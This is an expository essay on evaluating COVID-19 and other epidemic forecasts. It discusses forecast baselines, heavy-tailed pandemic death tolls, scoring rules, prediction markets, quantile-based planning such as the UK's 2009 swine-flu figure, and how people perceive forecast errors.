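Once an epidemic is under way, most forecast hubs build the baseline from recent data. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's baseline used the latest week's reported deaths as the median forecast for every future week and based the spread on past weekly changes, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. Because this baseline assumes no trend, it does badly when deaths are growing fast.

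*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used a similar rule and later added two others, one of which multiplies the latest count by its most recent growth. Suppose weekly deaths have risen from 1,000 to 2,000. For four weeks later, the first rule gives 2,000 deaths a week and the multiplying rule gives 32,000, a difference of 1.2 log units. If the actual number is 30,000, a forecast of 10,000 is far better than the first baseline and far worse than the second.

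Researchers have not agreed on which baseline to use. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* notes that the right baseline for epidemics is not obvious. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs and found that the choice strongly affects how good forecasts look. A judge can protect against this by naming two baselines before scoring, one that assumes no change and one that assumes steady growth.

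### A baseline from past pandemics

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* asks modellers to compare their forecasts with a benchmark and justify their choice, but says one may not exist for a new pathogen. In that case, a judge can draw a baseline from history.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. (This is the Taleb who later argued with Ioannidis.) To turn such a list into a baseline, a judge picks the epidemics that had reached the same stage as the new one, looks up their final tolls, and takes the middle one as the guess. The spread of the tolls gives the uncertainty. With the list's central estimates, the result is:

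| Deaths so far (at least) | Epidemics that got this far | Middle final toll | Average log error of that guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 55 | 150,000 | 0.85 |
| 200,000 | 25 | 1.5 million | 0.60 |
| 1 million | 18 | about 2.1 million | 0.57 |

A baseline guess made knowing only that a disease had killed 10,000 people would have missed by a factor of about 7 on average, so a tenfold miss at that stage is only slightly worse. By the time 200,000 people have died, a tenfold miss is 1.7 times as bad as the baseline's. These averages make the baseline look slightly better than it is, because its guesses come from the same epidemics used to test them.

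If the running example had started this way, the baseline of 150,000 would have missed the toll of a million by 0.82 orders of magnitude. The low and high forecasters each missed by 1, so both would have had a skill of −0.2.

Chroniclers were more likely to record epidemics that became large, so guesses based on the list are probably too high for a disease that has only just reached 10,000 deaths. The list also gives COVID-19 only 133,500 deaths, because Cirillo and Taleb compiled it in April 2020. WHO now estimates 22.1 million, which is 2.2 log units higher.

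The judge also has to decide whether to adjust for population. The Antonine plague of 165 to 180 killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population. The same share of today's population would be 283 million people. Six epidemics in the list killed at least 10 million people, and adjusting for population raises that count to 14.

### How heavy is the tail?

Six epidemics account for 90% of all the deaths on the list, and the Black Death alone for 39%. The average toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. If a distribution has a finite average, the largest event's share of the total shrinks towards zero as the list grows. Cirillo and Taleb plotted that share and found that it did not shrink towards zero.

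They then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations, to fit a curve to the 35% of epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. For very large tolls, the curve becomes a power law:

chance that the toll exceeds x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ)

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how heavy the tail is. They estimated ξ at 1.62, so 1/ξ is 0.62, and a toll ten times larger is only about four times rarer. Each order of magnitude therefore adds about 2.4 times as much to the average as the one below it, so the sum grows without limit and the average is infinite. It would be finite only if ξ were below 1.

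Historical tolls are uncertain, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the estimate on 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20%. In another 10,000 copies, they removed between one and seven epidemics. The estimate of ξ consistently stayed above 1. Varying the tolls by 20% is a mild test, since their own range for the 1918 influenza runs from 17 million to 100 million deaths, but they also report that their findings hold for the low and high estimates. A greater weakness is that the standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the estimate of 1.62 is only 1.2 standard errors above 1. They acknowledge that more data could make the average finite, but argue that the toll would still be too erratic for a sample average to be reliable.

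Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, found a similar tail with different data. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls, and left out those that vaccines or treatments had ended. They studied intensity, the deaths per year as a share of the world's population, instead of total deaths. The exponent was 0.71, which makes a tenfold greater intensity about five times rarer. Because the exponent is below 1, the average is again infinite if the curve continues for ever.

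Marani and colleagues also counted how often epidemics started, so they could estimate yearly probabilities. These give a baseline for forecasts that state the chance of passing a threshold. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would kill about 46 million people a year today. At the 2000–2019 rate of new epidemics, Marani and colleagues expect one that intense every 400 years on average, a chance of 0.25% a year. At the rate around 1918, the average interval was 91 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often as now, it would be 127 years. The baseline therefore varies more than fourfold depending on which period a judge treats as typical.

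For COVID-19 they estimated an interval of 59 years, using the 3.5 million deaths reported in the first 72 weeks. They got 209 years when they assumed that restrictions had prevented seven of every eight deaths. WHO's excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 give an intensity about three times the reported one, so the corresponding interval lies between 59 and 209 years.

The main critic, the physicist Álvaro Corral, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He found that a power law may be compatible with the data but that the evidence is inconclusive. Other curves with finite averages also fit, including a truncated lognormal.

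### When the average is infinite

When the average toll is infinite, the expected natural-scale CRPS no longer favours honest forecasts. An honest forecaster's expected CRPS is the area under F(x)(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the probability of a toll of x or lower. With a power-law tail, that area is finite only if ξ is below 1. At ξ = 1.62, the expected score is infinite for every forecaster. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery's proof of strict propriety requires a finite average.

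The score for any single pandemic is still finite as long as ξ is below 2, but it can depend partly on death tolls larger than the world's population. Suppose a forecaster reports a power law that starts at 200,000 deaths with ξ = 1.62, and a million people die. About 9% of the natural-scale CRPS comes from the probability assigned to more than 8 billion deaths. If ξ were 2.14, one standard error above the estimate, the score would be infinite.

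An epidemic can't kill more than the world's population, so the true average toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed each toll before fitting the power law. Their formula barely changes tolls far below the world's population but stretches those near it, so that the whole population corresponds to infinity. They then converted the results back to deaths. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, this gave an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical list.

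In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) objects that many transformations would serve the same purpose and that each gives a different average. He compared several, assuming a world population of 8 billion and a simplified power law that starts at 200,000 deaths.

| Assumption about the largest tolls | Average toll above 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
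| Power law that stops abruptly at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Power law that fades out on a scale of 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Power law that fades out on a scale of 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Power law that fades out on a scale of 80 million | 2.7 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of ten, although all five start from the same exponent. Cirillo and Taleb's average is the highest because their transformation moves all the probability of tolls above the total population to just below it. Under the simplified power law, about 1 in 700 epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths would kill nearly everyone. At about 8 billion deaths each, these epidemics add about 11 million deaths to the average. Corral sees no physical reason for such a concentration of probability.

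The records can't show which curve is right, because the curves (apart from those that fade out early) are nearly the same up to a billion deaths, and Corral calculates about a 1% chance that 72 epidemics would include even one that large. He concludes that calculating the average is pointless and that people assessing risk should use other measures. A baseline should therefore state a median and quantiles, which depend much less on the cut-off.

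The log scale avoids most of this. If a toll follows a power law, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, which has a finite average. With ξ = 1.62, that average is 0.70 units above the starting point. Stopping the power law at 8 billion deaths changes it by less than 0.01. On the natural scale, the same cutoff turns an infinite average into 18.3 million. The log-scale CRPS therefore remains proper and usable. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) calls the same contrast a paradox, in which the number of deaths has no defined average but the epidemic's exponential growth rate has a thin tail.

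The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so an epidemic's expected remaining growth on the log scale is the same however large it already is. That helps explain why the historical baseline hardly improves between 200,000 and a million deaths. The deaths so far set a minimum for the final toll, but an epidemic that has killed a million people may still kill many more.

### Prediction markets against simple forecasts

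Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices imply probabilities, have a good record on elections. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) tested one of them, Polymarket, on two diseases in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*.

The influenza comparison used 16 prediction markets on the cumulative rate of US hospital admissions between January and May 2026. Each market covered one week and split the possible rates into ranges. The market prices were compared with one-week-ahead forecasts from the teams in the CDC's FluSight hub. The measles comparison used markets on the number of US cases by the end of each month. No forecasting hub covers measles, so the baseline was an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own past values. Every forecast was converted to the market's ranges and scored with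 the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

On influenza, the markets ranked between the 14th and 23rd percentiles of the FluSight models, depending on the score, and the FluSight ensemble beat them on all three scores. Dudley and Magdaleno also searched for the best way to weight the market's probabilities against the ensemble's. The best mixture gave the market no weight under the Brier and logarithmic scores. Under the CRPS it gave the market 18%, but the score improved only from 1.885 to 1.873. They chose the weights using the same 16 events they scored them on, which biases the search towards giving the market some weight.

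The ARIMA model had better scores on measles in every month from January to April 2026, and its logarithmic score was about 34% better on average. Traders could see the same case counts as the model, along with the news.

One problem was that the markets gave probability to impossible outcomes. A cumulative rate can't fall, yet the first influenza market put 7.8% of the probability on rates below the latest published one. By the fourth market, that share was about 1%. Trading was also thin, at $15,000 to $25,000 in an average week, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 US election.

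Only the measles comparison used a simple baseline. The FluSight ensemble is more sophisticated, so losing to it doesn't mean the markets forecast badly. The timing of the comparison is also debatable. Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's scores over its whole life, which they think helped the markets because later prices reflect newer data. But prices from before the FluSight teams submitted their forecasts reflect older data, which would put the markets at a disadvantage.

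The sample is also small, covering one platform, four months of measles results and part of one influenza season. Both diseases had long records and changed fairly little within a week or a month, which makes a simple rule hardest to beat. A simple rule does much worse at the start of a pandemic, and the study had no market on a new disease.

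## Weigh a forecast that was too high against one that was too low

Two forecasts with the same size of log error can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether they were too high or too low. Suppose a health ministry buys one unit of supplies for each death it expects, and a million people die. A forecast of 100,000 deaths leaves the ministry 900,000 units short, and a forecast of 10 million leaves it with 9 million to spare. If a missing unit does 9 times as much harm as a spare one, the low forecast does as much harm as 8.1 million spare units, slightly less than the high forecast. If a missing unit does 20 times as much harm, the low forecast does as much harm as 18 million spare units, twice as much as the high forecast.

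The two forecasts do equal harm when the cost ratio c_u/c_o is exactly 10. In general, if the toll is y, a forecast k times too high leaves (k − 1)y spare units, and a forecast k times too low falls short by (1 − 1/k)y. The excess is k times the shortfall, so the harms are equal when c_u/c_o = k. Treating equal log errors as equally harmful therefore assumes a cost ratio of 10 for tenfold misses and 100 for hundredfold ones. The real ratio doesn't change with the size of the miss, so a judge should report the log error as a measure of accuracy and work out the harm separately.

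### The best number to plan for

The ministry has to choose a number x before anyone knows the toll. Let F(x) be the probability that x or fewer people will die. One more unit saves c_u if the toll exceeds x, which has probability 1 − F(x), and wastes c_o if it doesn't. The ministry should keep adding units as long as c_u × (1 − F(x)) is larger than c_o × F(x). The two sides are equal when

F(x) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

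so the best number to plan for is the c_u/(c_u + c_o) quantile of the forecast. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, give the rule as 1 − C/L, where C is the price of a unit and L the loss from each unit of unmet need. The two forms agree, because a spare unit wastes C, while a missing one costs L but saves the purchase price, so c_o = C and c_u = L − C.

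Take the lognormal belief from earlier, with a median of 1,000,000 deaths and a σ of 1.40.

| Cost of a missing unit : cost of a spare one | Quantile | Best number to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 166,000 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 2.6 million |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 6.0 million |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | 10 million |
| 99 : 1 | 99% | 26 million |

If being one unit short is nine times as bad as having one to spare, the ministry should plan for e^(1.28 × 1.40), or about six times the median. This gives an expected cost equivalent to 11.9 million spare units, against 17.8 million if it plans for the median. A ministry that plans well will usually look alarmist afterwards, because its number has a 90% chance of being too high and a 36% chance of being at least ten times too high.

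The high forecaster's 10 million could have come from someone whose median was exactly right, but for whom a unit of shortfall was 19 times as bad as a unit of excess. A judge therefore needs to know whether a published figure is a median or a planning number. The fair way to score a planning number is to penalize it by c_u for each unit of shortfall and c_o for each unit of excess, then average over many outbreaks. This is the quantile score, which is proper. Averaging it over all quantiles gives the CRPS, up to a constant factor. Gerding and colleagues point out that researchers weight all quantiles equally in the WIS to match the CRPS, not because equal weights suit any particular public health decision.

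The rule assumes that every missing unit does the same harm. If a shortage does much more harm once hospitals are full, the best number is higher than the rule gives. The rule also covers only quantities. Closing schools is closer to a yes-or-no decision, and by the same reasoning it is worth doing if the probability of disaster is greater than the loss from closing them divided by the loss that closing them would prevent in a disaster.

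### The UK's 65,000 deaths

In July 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, the UK government published planning assumptions that allowed for up to 65,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case". By 18 March 2010 the UK had recorded 457. The worst-case figure was 142 times the recorded count, a log error of 2.15.

The UK's health ministers asked Dame Deirdre Hine, a physician, to review the response to the pandemic. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) found the response "proportionate and effective", and she thought the preparations had been good value because vaccine is cheap compared with the lives it saves. But she reported unease about the figure of 65,000 deaths. Officials had set each input at its own reasonable worst case, and all of these happening together was much less likely than any one of them.

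Combining worst cases produces a toll that is much less likely to be exceeded than any of its inputs. Suppose the toll is the number of people who fall ill multiplied by the share of them who die. A planner is equally unsure of both on the log scale and sets each at a level it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the two are independent and lognormal, the toll has only a 1% chance of exceeding the planner's number. With three such inputs, the chance is about 0.2%. Under the quantile rule, planning for a 5% chance suits a cost ratio of 19 to 1, and planning for a 1% chance suits 99 to 1. The planner who combines two worst cases has therefore unintentionally raised the cost ratio about fivefold.

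The UK's plans from before 2009 had the same fault on a larger scale, with a worst case of 750,000 deaths. A planning paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) allowed for the deaths of up to 2.5% of people with symptoms. At that rate, 750,000 deaths would mean 30 million people ill. The paper said that very high illness and death rates were unlikely to occur together, but still advised organisations to plan for 750,000 deaths.

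England's chief medical officer told journalists that the 2009 figures were not predictions, but many people still believed the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. Hine found that modellers could say little at first, because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus without becoming ill enough to see a doctor. After the first wave, their forecasts of the second were very accurate. The government never used those forecasts publicly, because it was still focused on the planning assumptions. A ministry can avoid this confusion by publishing its median forecast next to its planning number.

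Planners lowered the worst case as they learned more. The UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for planners*, issued on 22 October 2009, cut the share of people who might fall ill from 30% to 12% and the deaths to "up to a further 1,000". About 320 people died after 29 October, so the revised figure was about three times too high. The drop from 65,000 to 1,000 deaths is about 1.8 log units. The lower illness rate accounts for about 0.4 of that, and a lower death rate among the ill accounts for the remaining 1.4.

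It is hard to say how much the 65,000 figure cost. According to Williams (2010), the public sector spent £1.2 billion on the pandemic, of which £654.75 million went on preparing for one in advance. By mid-May, two months before it published the figure, the government had also announced agreements for up to 90 million doses of vaccine. Some of the waste came from the contracts. Baxter accepted a break clause, but GSK refused, and the UK was committed to its GSK order even after it became clear that one dose per person would do instead of two. Hine recommended contracts that let the government change the quantity later. Such contracts reduce the cost of unneeded doses, so a high planning figure wastes less money when the pandemic turns out to be mild.

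She also described planning for the most likely outcome instead of the worst, watching events closely and changing course if necessary. She wanted ministers to choose deliberately between the two approaches early in a pandemic. The quantile rule suggests that a ministry can start near the median if it can quickly buy more supplies to correct a shortfall, but that it needs to start higher for vaccine if that takes months to make.

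### Sharing out scarce supplies

Sometimes a government can't buy more and has to decide where to send what it has. The allocation score of Gerding and colleagues measures how useful a forecast would be for that decision:

1. Start with a fixed supply of K units and a probabilistic forecast of need for each region.
2. Divide the supply so that the expected unmet need, according to the forecast, is as small as possible. This happens when every region has the same forecast probability of running short. Otherwise, moving a unit to the region more likely to run short would help.
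3. When the true needs are known, add up the unmet need in all regions.
4. Subtract the unmet need that even someone with perfect foresight couldn't have avoided.

The score is the unmet need under the forecast's allocation minus the unmet need under perfect foresight, so 0 is perfect. In one example, the forecasts for two regions are exponential distributions, which are simple and skewed, with means of 1 and 4. With 10 units to share, the best division based on these forecasts is 2 and 8. The regions then need 1 and 10, so the larger one is 2 units short. Perfect foresight would have left a shortage of 1, because the total need was 11, and the forecast scores 2 − 1 = 1. With only 5 units, the forecast sends 1 and 4 and leaves 6 units of need unmet. Perfect foresight would also leave 6 unmet, so the score is 0. The choice of forecast matters most when supply is close to total need.

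A forecast with means of 2 and 8 leads to the same division and gets the same score. For forecasts of this shape, one that is ten times too high everywhere scores the same as one that is ten times too low everywhere, because only the proportions between regions count. When buying supplies, by contrast, the overall level matters.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states, made 14 days ahead during the Omicron wave of the winter of 2021–22. They imagined a national supply of 15,000 units, with each new patient needing one. The table shows averages over 13 weeks. "Per capita" means dividing the supply by population, without using a forecast.

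| Model | Allocation score (avoidable unmet need) | Rank by WIS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 389 | 2 |
| Per capita | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 483 | 4 |
| CU-select | 502 | 3 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 1 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 594 | 5 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 7 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 8 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 9 |

The models ranked in broadly the same order on allocation as on WIS, but the one with the best WIS came fourth among the models. Only the hub's main ensemble did better than dividing resources in proportion to population.

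Rankings changed much more in single weeks. For 3 January 2022, near the national peak, USC-SI_kJalpha had the best WIS of ten models, followed by JHUAPL-Bucky. CU-select came fourth because it was too low in most states, which the WIS penalised heavily. But CU-select came first on the allocation score, with 669, and JHUAPL-Bucky came third from last, with 1,358. JHUAPL-Bucky was closer to the actual number in many states, but an allocation based on it would have given too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's underestimates were more nearly proportional across states, so they distorted the allocation less.

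The exercise is hypothetical and covers a single wave. The modellers had submitted only quantiles, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution, and they acknowledge that doing this after the fact makes the score improper. A forecast hub could avoid the problem by announcing the score in advance and asking teams for their allocations. The score also doesn't account for fairness between regions, and it doesn't suit vaccines or anything else that changes how many people fall ill.

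### The dispute between Ioannidis and Taleb

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters published opposing statements on COVID-19 forecasts, and both sides expanded them into journal papers. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, argued that inflated forecasts had done serious harm. Their examples included:

| Forecast | What happened | Log error |
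|---|---|---|
| New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds | 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April 2020 | 0.88 |
| Over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening | 896 deaths | 1.41 |
| 3,100 to 65,000 UK deaths from swine flu | 457 recorded deaths | 0.83 to 2.15 |

Some of these examples are weaker than others. New York closed most workplaces before its peak, so the forecast may have been for a different epidemic from the one that happened. The swine flu example mixes a planning number with a forecast, although even the bottom of the range was almost seven times the number of recorded deaths. If the UK had missed deaths at the worldwide rate, the true toll would have been about 7,000, inside the range. The UK probably missed far fewer, though Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* warns that the pandemic was not as mild as many people believe.

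Better evidence that epidemic forecasts lean high comes from the 35 Ebola predictions that Nadella and colleagues collected. Twenty-five were too high, including, as expected, 11 of the 12 that assumed the worst case, but also four of the seven that assumed every intervention would happen. Some forecasts are too low. One COVID-19 paper gave Italy a worst case of 50,562 cases by the end of May 2020, but Italy had more than 230,000 by then.

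Ioannidis and colleagues listed harms from the response to the pandemic. Patients with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals, doctors delayed cancer treatment, and hospitals that had cleared their wards for a surge lost money and laid off staff. They cited an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis between 2020 and 2025. They argued that anyone who plans for the extreme case of the disease should also consider the extreme case of the harm from the response. Some of this harm would have happened without any forecast, since fear of infection also keeps people out of hospitals.

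Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that forecasters and critics were both wrong, because a single number is the wrong thing to forecast when rare, enormous outcomes dominate. A single outcome can't show whether such a forecast was good or bad. They also argued that uncertainty about growth raises the expected toll. In the running example, suppose two growth rates are equally likely, one producing 100,000 deaths and the other 10 million. The rate midway between them would produce 1 million deaths, but the average toll is 5.05 million, about five times as many.

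They concluded that precautions should be based on the extreme outcomes, just as the Dutch build dykes for extreme floods and not for the average sea level. People buy fire insurance before they see a fire, and waiting for better data is harmful when infections are multiplying. They also denied that the disease and the economy can be treated separately. Restaurants in Sweden lost many customers although the government had not ordered a lockdown. They preferred early and fairly cheap measures: quarantining travellers, preventing superspreading events and wearing masks. They described lockdowns as the result of failing to take these measures in time.

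Ioannidis and colleagues answered that serious modellers already use whole distributions. They accepted immediate lockdowns when tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, and they too favoured masks and hand washing, but they objected to the insurance analogy. A seat belt costs almost nothing, they argued, whereas a long lockdown is like banning all commuting, or paying more for fire insurance than the house is worth. They also asked which worst case Taleb meant, since preparing for an event with a 0.1% chance costs a different amount from preparing for one with a 0.001% chance.

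The two sides therefore disagree less about point forecasts than they seem to. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb about point forecasts but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard". Taleb and colleagues thought even that was too optimistic, because past data contain too few extreme events to show the tail directly.

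They disagreed more sharply about the historical evidence for a heavy tail. Ioannidis and colleagues objected that Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics contains only famous ones, and that thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without leaving a record. Taleb and colleagues replied that studying extremes means selecting them on purpose, and that random samples of 30 epidemics from the list gave similarly heavy tails.

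Adding the missing small outbreaks doesn't change the shape of the curve above 200,000 deaths, so the tail estimate stands, but it does lower the chance that a new outbreak will get that far. Of the outbreaks on the list, 35% passed 200,000 deaths. If the true number of outbreaks were 100 times larger and all the missing ones were small, the chance would be 0.35%. The objection therefore matters a great deal for a virus that has just appeared, but very little for COVID-19 in June 2020, which had already killed about 410,000 people.

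Planners also have to decide when to stop planning for the extreme. Ioannidis and colleagues wanted governments to drop extreme forecasts as reliable data came in, while Taleb and colleagues held that the tail stays the same however much people learn. With a lognormal belief and underestimates weighted nine times as heavily as overestimates, halving σ from 1.40 to 0.70 cuts the planning number from six times the median to about 2.5 times, much as the UK cut its worst case in October 2009. With the power law that Cirillo and Taleb fitted, the planning number is always about 42 times the deaths so far. On 8 June 2020, after 410,000 deaths, that gave 17 million. Officials eventually reported 7.0 million deaths, and WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths. One pandemic can't prove the power law right, but in June 2020 it was too early to treat the toll so far as a sign that the danger had been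 exaggerated.

The quantile rule also works when the average toll is infinite. The expected cost of any plan is then infinite, but the expected difference in cost between two plans is finite, so the ministry can still find the better one. The rule fails when the loss grows faster than the toll, as it would if a society collapsed. Taleb and colleagues had that case in mind when they rejected ordinary cost-benefit analysis for pandemics, comparing it to calculating the average return on Russian roulette.

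For anything short of ruin, the quantile rule determines which worst case to use, but only for someone who can say how much worse a shortfall is than an equal excess. Gerding and colleagues note that Ioannidis and his co-authors discussed the harm done by inaccurate forecasts without trying to quantify it. Every decision about how much to prepare implies some ratio, even if nobody states it. An official who thinks a shortfall is nine times as bad as an equal excess should plan for 6.0 million deaths under the lognormal belief, and one who thinks the reverse should plan for 166,000. The two plans differ by a factor of 36, although both officials believe the same forecast.

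## How wording and graphs change how large a miss looks

People who agree about the forecast and the death toll can still disagree about how bad the miss was, because there are many true ways to describe it. The table below gives some descriptions of the two forecasts in the running example, where a million people die. The last row assumes a world population of 8 billion.

| Measure | Low forecast (100,000) | High forecast (10,000,000) |
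|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the toll | "90% too low" | "900% too high" |
| Percentage of the forecast | "The toll was 900% higher than forecast" | "The toll was 90% lower than forecast" |
| Ratio | "A tenth of the toll" | "Ten times the toll" |
| Deaths | "Missed 900,000 deaths" | "Predicted 9 million deaths that never happened" |
| Order of magnitude | "Nearly the right order of magnitude" | "Nearly the right order of magnitude" |
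| Share of people who survive | "Wrong by 0.01 percentage points" | "Wrong by 0.1 percentage points" |

If a pandemic kills 1 million people after one forecaster predicted 100,000 deaths and another predicted 10 million, the low forecaster's defenders will probably say that the forecast missed by 90% of the actual toll and that the high forecaster missed by ten times as many deaths. Critics will say that ten times as many people died as the low forecaster expected. The high forecaster's defenders will prefer to say that the toll was 90% lower than forecast, or that both forecasters were off by one order of magnitude, while critics will say that the forecast was 900% too high or that it included 9 million imaginary deaths. Each side can find a percentage that suits it by dividing the error by either the forecast or the actual toll.

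The survival rate makes almost any forecast look good. Someone who predicted no deaths at all would have been wrong by 0.0125 percentage points.

"The right order of magnitude" can mean that two numbers have the same number of digits, are within a factor of ten of each other, or round to the same power of ten. The low forecast barely passes the second test and fails the other two. If one fewer person had died, making the toll 999,999, the forecast would have passed the first test too.

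### Why the first bit of error matters most

Wording can change how large a miss looks partly because people don't feel errors in proportion to their size. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 people, which found that each further unit of forecasting error mattered less to participants. In an example from a summary by Chicago Booth, the researchers' business school, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12.

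When two methods were equally accurate on average, people preferred the one whose accuracy varied more, because it had a better chance of being almost exactly right. They were also less willing to use the best possible algorithm when the task was unpredictable, since no method can be almost exactly right very often on such a task. The death toll of a new pandemic is very hard to predict, so the wish for an almost exact forecast may be one reason people prefer a confident commentator to a careful model.

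*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) followed this up with 16 studies. In one, about 250 people imagined predicting that a flower would have five spotted petals, and rated how happy they would be with their performance if it turned out to have five, four, three, two, one or none. On a nine-point scale, ratings fell by 2.30 points when the prediction was off by one instead of exactly right, and by no more than 0.95 points with each further petal of error. In another study, people rated how happy a man would be after betting that a die would land on 1. Ratings fell by 5.25 points with the first unit of error and by no more than 0.20 with each later one.

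The next table shows how much of the total loss in happiness came from each unit of error, based on ratings from people who passed a comprehension check. The last column shows what the shares would be if unhappiness grew with log(error + 1), which is 0 for a perfect forecast.

| Step | Flower | Die | Logarithm of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact to off by 1 | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| Off by 1 to off by 2 | 20% | 3% | 23% |
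| Off by 2 to off by 3 | 13% | 2% | 16% |
| Off by 3 to off by 4 | 11% | 3% | 12% |
| Off by 4 to off by 5 | 10% | 2% | 10% |

The flower ratings are fairly close to a logarithm, with some extra unhappiness for not being exactly right. The die ratings are closer to a simple division into right and wrong, perhaps because that is how bets work. Dietvorst suggests the curve could be logarithmic, a power function or something else.

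The ratings resemble the logarithm of the difference between forecast and outcome, so they don't show that people naturally think in log errors. The log error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, and it can move in the opposite direction from the ratings. In the flower study, as the real number of petals fell from five to one, the log error would have grown by larger and larger steps (0.10, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30), while the steps in people's ratings got smaller.

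The difference matters most for forecasts that are far too low. If a million people die, a forecast of 10,000 misses 990,000 deaths and a forecast of 1,000 misses 999,000. Someone who is less and less sensitive to further deaths will hardly distinguish the two forecasts, although their log errors are 2 and 3. The average logarithm of the CRPS favoured overconfident forecasts because it, too, takes the logarithm of an error after measuring it.

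Dietvorst also tested which forecasters people choose. In one study, 505 people compared two models over nine trials, then picked one to make the prediction that set their bonus. One model was exactly right eight times and missed the ninth outcome, an outlier, by 9. The other was off by 1 eight times and missed the outlier by 8. The expected bonus was the same, but 87% chose the first model. In a second study, 87% still chose the model with more exact answers, even though it paid about six cents less on average, out of a bonus of about a dollar. Someone choosing a pandemic forecaster this way would favour a person who was exactly right about eight small outbreaks but failed to foresee that the ninth would be a catastrophe.

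People's preference for exactly right forecasts has limits. When one model was exactly right in two of ten trials but off by 4 or 8 in the rest, and another was always off by 1, 92% of participants chose the second. The errors in all these studies were small whole numbers, and Dietvorst assumed that people mind overestimates and underestimates equally, so the same pattern may not hold for errors of millions of deaths.

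The preference for exactness also affects people's forecasts. Dietvorst showed participants 63 past departure times for a flight, including a few very long delays. The most common time was 6:10, the median was 6:13 and the mean was 6:18. When asked to predict the next departure, 41% gave a time within half a minute of 6:10, more than chose the median or the mean. A forecaster who did the same for a pandemic would name the single most likely death toll. For the lognormal belief used earlier, that toll is 141,000, about a seventh of the median.

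### Precise and wrong against vague and right

People also like precise ranges. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked participants to rank estimates of unknown quantities. Their later paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), describes one question, which asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants knew the correct answer was 159, but 90% of them preferred an estimate of 140 to 150, which was wrong, over one of 50 to 300.

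This choice is sensible, up to a point. The interval score favors the narrow range unless the forecasters claimed to be more than about 92% sure of their ranges. The narrow range missed by only 9 countries, while the wide one spanned 250 countries and gave very little information.

The same preference for narrow ranges would be a bad way to judge a tenfold miss. Suppose a million people die, and one forecaster gave a range of 80,000 to 120,000 and another gave 10,000 to 10 million. On the log scale, the wide range gets the better interval score if both forecasters claimed to be more than about 35% sure of their ranges. Yaniv and Foster didn't test misses that large, so we don't know whether people would still prefer the narrow range.

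Yaniv and Foster suggest measuring an error against the precision the forecaster claimed. They divide the distance between the true answer and the middle of the range by the range's width. The result is 1.4 for the narrow UN estimate and 22.5 for the forecast of 80,000 to 120,000 deaths. In their 1997 studies, students answered 42 general-knowledge questions, such as how high Mount Everest is, and the error was more than ten times the width in only 2% to 6% of answers. A listener who hears a narrow range therefore has some reason to expect a small error.

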